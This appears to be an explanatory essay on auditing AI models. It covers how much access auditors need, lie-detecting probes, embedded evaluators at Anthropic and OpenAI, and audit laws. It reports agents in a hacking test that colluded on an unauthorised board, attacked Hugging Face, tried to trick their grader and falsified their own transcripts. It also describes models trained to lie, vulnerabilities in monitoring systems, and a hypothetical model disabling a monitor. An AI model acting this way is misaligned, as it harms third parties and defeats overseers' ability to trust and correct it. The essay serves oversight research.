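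In one example, an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries only let the auditor compare answers and look for signs of flattery, but with access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has revealed their politics. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't keeping track of the user's politics and so can't be adjusting to them. This would be better evidence than many matching answers, although the classifier might have been too weak.

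O'Neil relies on records that aren't available to someone who can only send queries. Casper and colleagues count data about how a company has used its system as outside-the-box access, so her practice supports their view that auditors need more than queries, even though she sees no need to look inside the model. They, for their part, call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour.

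### Planted flaws in stroke predictions

A recent experiment supports O'Neil on the kind of question she has in mind. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some treated a known danger sign as a good sign, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off, such as a certain age.

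The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could invent patients and read the model's predictions for them. It audited each flawed copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed danger signs. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unflawed models. Its description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

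However, the instructions had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and the flaws were large. A simple program written by people who knew what they had planted found all 24. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unflawed models. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small. They couldn't find about 15% of the reported problems in the model, although some of these may have held for one patient that the auditor had invented.

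An auditor can also explore a model that takes 25 inputs quite thoroughly by changing one input at a time, which is impossible with a language model because it accepts any text.

### Three tasks and three resources

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how much access is worth, and whether an auditor can make up for a lack of it with more queries or more computing power. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, so that they could repeat the same audit under many different conditions:

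1. They chose a task with known answers, such as telling lies from honest replies.
2. They gave the probe a certain level of access, a certain number of queries and a certain size, which stood for the auditor's computing power.
3. They trained the probe on some of the known answers and tested it on others.
4. They repeated this for every combination of access, queries and size, with 64 runs for each.

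If two combinations give the same score, an auditor could substitute one for the other. For example, a developer that refuses to show its model's activations might offer more queries instead.

### A gap between two averages

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. Each classifier used five inputs to answer yes or no.

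This task needs many answers because averages from small samples are unreliable. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, so the true gap is 0.20. An auditor sends *n* applications, half from each group, and compares the approval rates. The standard error of the result, its typical distance from the true gap, is

√(0.96/*n*).

With 100 applications this is about 0.10, half the size of the gap, and with 10,000 it is about 0.01. The auditor needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals.

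The experiment gave a similar result. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers, the layers between a model's input and its output, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so a pass/fail check suits it well once the parties agree on the groups and the largest acceptable gap. Choosing the groups takes judgment, because a model can treat men and women equally on average and still treat older women badly.

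### The right answer to a different question

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank asked about one loan applicant could return the decision for another. Goyal and colleagues made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

They measured success by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose the probe gives two false responses suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a false response with an honest one, and the false response has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually gives honest responses higher suspicion scores than false ones.

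When the probe saw only the prediction, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "no" looks the same whether it is the answer for this applicant or another, so to tell them apart the auditor would already have to know what the model should have answered.

Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that later layers lose. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, including probes trained on only one query per model, which did little better than chance. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

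How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variant of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues substituted the most similar input with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence. The model was then barely confident in its answers to the substitutes, so the auditor could detect the cheating almost every time from the raw score alone.

This is the study's clearest case of outputs alone being useless, but it doesn't prove that the auditor must look inside the model. A zero-knowledge proof that ties each output to its input and a fixed set of weights would expose the switch without revealing any layer. A narrow check can catch a suspected cheat once the parties can state it that precisely.

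### One layer is worth thousands of transcripts

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive the user. For example, when asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama lied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

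The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average. For this task, an auditor who already had one layer would gain little from access to more.

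The pattern varied between models. Using only the reply text, a smaller probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities did better than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.88 against 0.85), so the auditor could have made up for less access with more data. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

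The comparison is also biased towards activations, because the probe received the text as compressed word counts, without the word order. A human auditor could have read the sentence and looked up Bishkek. The lies in the training data were all wrong answers to questions with known answers, so a careful fact-checker with black-box access could have caught nearly all of them. Activations would be more useful where the auditor can't look up the truth, for example when checking a model's statement that it has no hidden goal.

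### How many lies does a high score catch?

A probe with an AUROC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, can still miss many lies when an auditor can tolerate few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that had sometimes falsified information and reported an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the dishonest runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. A few honest cases with very high scores can have this effect, because the auditor then has to set the alarm threshold above most of the lies.

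Lies may also be rare. Suppose a detector catches 18.9% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies that include 100 lies, it would flag about 19 lies and 999 honest replies. An auditor could still use the detector to choose which replies to read first, but not to determine whether a given reply is a lie.

### Lies that the probe hadn't seen

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lies. In the first set, the user stated a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model chose a different option from the one it normally chose. In the third, it misdescribed its character, for example by calling itself selfish when it normally called itself supportive.

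With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Each model's results, averaged over probes of different sizes, were as follows.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Chooses a different option | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Misdescribes its character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

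Even the 0.87 overstates the probe's performance, because many of the honest replies in that set were a plain "yes". When every reply was a denial, Qwen's score fell to 0.62.

More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. When the model chose a different option, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the layers, and the probe for Mistral fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Training on more examples of the old kind of lie didn't help either. With full access, the average score on new lies was 0.70 after 300 training transcripts and 0.67 after 3,000.

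The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. They were not given the hidden instructions, but the activations came from a model that had been given them. On Llama, the score fell least for lies about the model's character, and the instructions sometimes told the model to lie in those cases too.

Bad labels could explain part of the drop. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found errors in the data behind the two kinds of lie that involve a harmful purpose. But their own tests, on 13 models they trained to hold a belief and deny it, gave a similar result. One model "knew" that the user was a woman and used feminine endings when it translated her sentences into French, but when she asked, it said it had no information about her gender.

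Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. Two activation probes and a detector based on word probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A judge that read these models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed.

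Lies that a model tells without being instructed to may be even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% from one with 70 billion. The missed lies were subtle, so a human reader might have missed many of them too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly when a model lied to please the user.

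Auditors with deeper access therefore still have to imagine the fault in advance. Someone has to choose the examples that a probe learns from. An auditor who relies on the probe's output is running another fixed test, with activations as the input.

### Training on a wider range of lies

More varied training data may help where more of the same data doesn't. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreported what their tools had returned.

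In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so nobody could have told from the denial which model was lying. The probe scored 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

This is strong evidence that access to activations helps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed in the same setting. An auditor with black-box access could still have asked both models other questions, and one model's answers might have exposed it. But if a model lies consistently, the only evidence may be in its activations.

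The new probes target only statements that the model believes to be false, so a model that misleads people with carefully chosen truths would be outside their scope. Auditors also can't be sure that the next lie will resemble any of the 28 sources. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be almost perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than chance elsewhere. Its tests include a lie-detection competition that ranks entries by their average score on ten sets of lies kept out of training. Those scores are a better guide than scores on familiar lies, although ten sets can't cover every kind of lie.

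### Would human auditors get the same results?

The scores of Goyal and colleagues are lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources. Their probes also used fixed sets of queries, whereas a human auditor can follow up on a strange answer. Black-box access could therefore be more valuable than the experiment suggests.

White-box access could also be more valuable than the experiment suggests. The experiment measured the benefit of reading more layers, but it didn't let anyone compute attacks, fine-tune the model or search the training data, which are among the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for deeper access. So the finding that one layer is nearly as good as six isn't evidence about whether an auditor should be allowed to fine-tune. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers, and Goyal and colleagues say their results don't represent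 every kind of audit.

A study of human auditors would also have to check that they used the internal evidence and were not merely impressed by it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), which studies audit reports written with the help of a language model, includes a suitable control in which the internal evidence supplied belongs to a different case. If reports based on the wrong evidence were just as good, the internal evidence would have contributed nothing. The paper does not claim that white-box access generally improves audits.

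## Auditors inside AI companies in 2026

The probes in those experiments could use only the data they received. A person inside a company can notice something odd in a log, ask an engineer about it and request more logs. In 2026, outside researchers began doing this at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then argued with OpenAI about how much they should see.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments that give outsiders access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. On-site inspection is common in fields such as nuclear safeguards, banking and meat production.

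### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the AI agents the company uses in its own research and operations. The system is meant to flag harmful behaviour for staff to review. The researcher found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A company could also test its monitors with a pass/fail check, such as requiring them to flag at least 990 of a set of 1,000 recorded examples of misbehaviour. This would take little effort, and the company could repeat it after every software change and publish only the result. But the check would miss anything outside the set, whereas the METR researcher could look for new weaknesses. The company could then add examples of those weaknesses to the set.

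Anthropic's customers can't use its internal monitors, so an outsider would have needed special access to run this test. This argument for access is separate from the one about weights and activations, because the researcher needed access to the monitors whether or not they could also look inside a model.

In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. Both companies' own testing had evidently missed some vulnerabilities, but neither exercise could show how many remained.

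### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they tried to trick the program that marked their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

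OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Dates | Reason for the visit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | The original plan | A first report, with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together |
| August 5–6 | To answer those questions and run more experiments | A second report, which noted that the data were incomplete |
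| August 15–16 | To work with a fuller set of transcripts | The public report of August 26 |

The investigation had to answer seven questions, including what the agents did and when, how they collaborated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own records. OpenAI set the period to be covered as June 26 to July 13. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, or OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problems. The researchers had fixed questions, as in a pass/fail check, but could answer them in their own words.

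The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected data for them. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the researchers couldn't query the model involved or look directly at relevant infrastructure data. Although they could read an agent's reasons for joining the attack, they couldn't test whether the same model would have joined even if its task had been solvable.

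The researchers also had far too much to read. If all three had worked on all six days and done nothing else, each would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of those the researchers evaluated, a problem that doesn't arise in warhead inspections because a warhead can't alter the inspector's notes.

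The repeat visits corrected at least one mistake. "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the message board, and the researchers first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to one agent that organised much of the others' work and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A report based only on the first visit would probably have contained the mistake. To correct it, the researchers had to return with new questions, and OpenAI had to let them. Even then, a small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data.

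Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model long before its release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo adds a third difficulty, evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise tests), but the first two would remain without it.

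### Which employee?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support.

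"Employee-like" leaves a lot open, because a company's accountants and its senior safety researchers see very different things. On September 18, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for five things:

1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
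2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
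5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The company can still withhold its customers' sensitive data.

Some signatories work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in generous terms. But the letter would also bar evaluators from doing other business with the companies they assess.

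The second condition also has a statistical argument in its favour. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in a company's monitoring. A second team, working separately, finds 10, and 4 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team has found a third of the weaknesses known to the first. If it has also found a third of all the weaknesses, then

total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

Together the teams have found 18, so an estimated 12 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. A single team's list wouldn't support even this rough estimate.

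Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, break the arrangements down into seven questions.

| Question | Possible answers | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, the models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with a specific reason for any refusal |
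| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations of serious incidents and major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
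| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time the government |

A company could invite evaluators for two days, at a time it chose, publish nothing and still call it an embedded assessment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI promised on September 22 to let outsiders assess models during training, but named no partner and set no access terms.

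### Apollo's four claims

Giving an auditor an employee's badge doesn't tell anyone what the audit should establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) starts instead from what a developer needs to be able to say. Apollo is concerned with subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors. It argues that a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently make four claims:

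1. Training didn't give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model has never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, someone would notice.

Part of the pass/fail check returns when both sides know the claims before the audit. The auditor can't pursue whatever seems interesting, and the developer can't respond to a finding by changing the subject. A reader of the final report can also check whether the evidence supports each claim.

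But the auditor still has to decide what counts as subversion. If a model switches off a monitor that was slowing it down and then earns a reward for finishing a coding task quickly, training may have rewarded subversion or only speed. The auditor also has to decide what evidence to look for. Apollo Research wants assessments of training to cover saved versions of the model from different stages, the training tasks and reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs, which is more than any single measurement covers.

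The company has records of what its agents did, so the third claim looks most like something an auditor could simply check. Because the records come from real work, they also avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness. But attempts at subversion may be very rare. Suppose five of a company's million agent transcripts contain an attempt. An auditor who read 3,000 at random would have only a 1.5% chance of seeing one of the five. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 45% of the transcripts (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

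No auditor can read 450,000 transcripts, so software has to search them first. The third claim depends on the fourth, because software that can't recognise subversive reasoning won't find it. The auditor might test the software on known examples, which would itself be a pass/fail check, and then choose which parts of the records to examine more closely.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what each would do.

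Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems. Apollo would also have access to researchers who could explain them.

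METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI asked it to include failures that the company's own tests and monitors might have missed. Within the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and decide what to search for next. Of the four pilots, this one comes closest to an open-ended audit, although it covers only a single run.

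Transluce, a non-profit research lab, planned to spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety documents. Transluce could request more, but OpenAI would decide whether to provide it. Transluce would publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

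Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, would help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which nobody forced OpenAI to run, and approves of OpenAI's choice of partners, but says the pilots don't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

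According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. METR has also continued to review the company's written claims. In October and November, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Such a review can catch weak arguments, but it doesn't by itself require the access an embedded evaluator would have.

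### One part of one model's training

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

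The word "initial" could explain some of the disagreement, because OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and access could begin narrowly and widen later. But OpenAI's description of the first stage already mentioned several models, test results and monitoring systems. If Meinke is right about the scope, the access is narrower than what OpenAI announced for the first stage alone, though the public statements don't show whether he is right.

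Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The argument that the access was insufficient is strong if Meinke's description is accurate. If Apollo found a reward for subversion in one part of one model's training, that could show that the first claim is false. But evidence from that part couldn't show that the claim is true of the rest of the training, and it would reveal little about how OpenAI's agents behaved in internal use.

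METR's first phase also covers only one training run, but METR is asking what went wrong in that run. How much access an auditor has matters less than whether that access suits the question being asked.

Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on December 5. If they don't reach an agreement, Apollo can still explain publicly what it couldn't assess, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. Even a disappointing report that three of the four claims remain untested would be useful to readers.

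Faisal writes that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate leading models, and has pointed to outside organisations like Apollo as the alternative. That argument is weaker if those organisations can't get enough access to reach a conclusion.

### What may leave the building

A warhead inspector can take home everything she sees under the neutron protocol, because she sees only harmless totals. The designers did not have to decide separately what she could see and what she could tell others. In an embedded assessment, these are separate decisions. A developer can let auditors read sensitive material and still restrict what they take away or publish.

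| Case | What the outsider may look at | What the outsider may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron check of a warhead | Bubble counts near the agreed total | The same counts |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Messages, transcripts and reasoning from one incident | The general scope and terms, plus whatever non-public findings OpenAI didn't redact |
| Apollo's pilot, as announced | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, in which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
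| Transluce's pilot | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |

The first controls apply to devices and people. OpenAI will provide on-site computers and infrastructure for Transluce's staff, and can screen the staff beforehand for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its general rules for the pilots also cover cooling-off periods, which usually bar people from certain jobs for a time after they have seen a company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site.

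Auditors need similar controls in their own offices. METR (2026) manages its staff's computers centrally and allows only approved programs to run on them. Researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and the most sensitive documents open only on authorised machines. METR also monitors its systems for signs of hijacked accounts or unauthorised access to data.

Other controls apply to the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR states at the front of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but METR has staked its reputation on it.

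Apollo's terms are meant to stop OpenAI from using confidentiality to hide bad news. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is useful, but the two sides may disagree about OpenAI's motive when a document is both confidential and embarrassing.

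Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish that finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

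The rule protects the company from mistakes and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the findings that are hardest to get from documents. Staff may also have their own reasons for caution. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three people involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who followed the dispute might hesitate to speak freely to an outsider.

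Transluce faces the strictest limit on publication. It can study at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. If it found a serious problem in one, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. This gap is significant because the agents in the ExploitGym tests included an unreleased internal model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

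Separating these decisions makes it easier to combine deep access with secrecy, which is an advantage over a sealed test. But the public then has to trust the auditor's account of evidence it can't see. The neutron protocol requires less trust because the inspector can compare the counts herself and doesn't need the host's permission to draw a conclusion.

### The costs of letting someone in

Developers also have to trust auditors to keep secrets, and attackers have targeted auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, someone stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR took time to notice because its ordinary tests use so many credits, and because the developer had supplied them for free, with no bill or spending limit.

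In May, attackers who may have wanted access to leading models spent some time looking for a way into METR's systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put sensitive data about models into a database that a software flaw made reachable from its public website. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR saw no sign that the attackers had found it or seen any non-public data. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) adds that nobody has attributed either attack to a known group.

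The damage was small because the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. But the database shows that developers' worries aren't just an excuse. An auditor that works with several companies may hold secrets belonging to all of them, and a small non-profit has less money to protect those secrets than the companies do.

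This is partly an argument for embedded assessments, because a flaw in the auditor's website can't expose sensitive transcripts that stay on the developer's own machines. But auditors who work in the developer's office may overhear or see things unrelated to their assignment, which Charnock and colleagues consider a greater risk to trade secrets than remote testing. They also mention the time both sides must spend, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company to reduce it.

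Auditors depend on the companies they audit for future access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free credits. But METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies. Its researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

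METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without the pressure. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Unlike Arthur Andersen at Enron, METR had no fee at stake, but it could still lose its next chance to investigate.

OpenAI can also influence Transluce's work because it approves the staff, pays for the computing and decides on requests for more access. Each power has a reasonable purpose. Approving staff, for example, can keep out people with conflicts of interest. Transluce can appeal a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly.

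The AI Evaluator Forum wants funding that continues even if a company dislikes the results, and Charnock and colleagues want the auditor and the company to agree on access rights before the work begins. Both measures would make it easier for an auditor to publish an unwelcome finding, but obliging the company to invite the auditor back would take a binding contract or a law.

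## What laws and accords let auditors see and ask them to certify

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 7, 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

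The main rules and proposals differ both in what outsiders may see and in what they have to conclude.

| Rule | Status | Access for outsiders | What they have to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with powers to evaluate models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand access to the model, including source code | Whether the developer complies, or whether the model poses a systemic risk |
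| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Whatever is adequate for the test | How the model performs in tests for systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | Nothing, because developers report on themselves |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Materials the audit reasonably requires | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill in Congress | Materials, records, staff and systems | Whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework |
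| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill in Congress | The same, unredacted and on request | Whether precautions against catastrophe are adequate |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No terms in the published deadlines | Whether the company's internal controls work |

The EU is the only one of these authorities that can already evaluate a model itself. The Commission can do this, or appoint independent experts to do it, when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a developer that refuses access. Because the Commission doesn't need an invitation, it doesn't have to stay on good terms with the companies it investigates, as METR does.

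The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators' access can include a model's activations if they are needed for a test.

California's SB 53, like New York's law and parts of the EU's, generally requires developers to assess their own risks and publish information about them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Outsiders can read what a developer publishes but have no right to check it against the company's records.

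### Necessary for what?

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary". Access to personnel is important. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving none.

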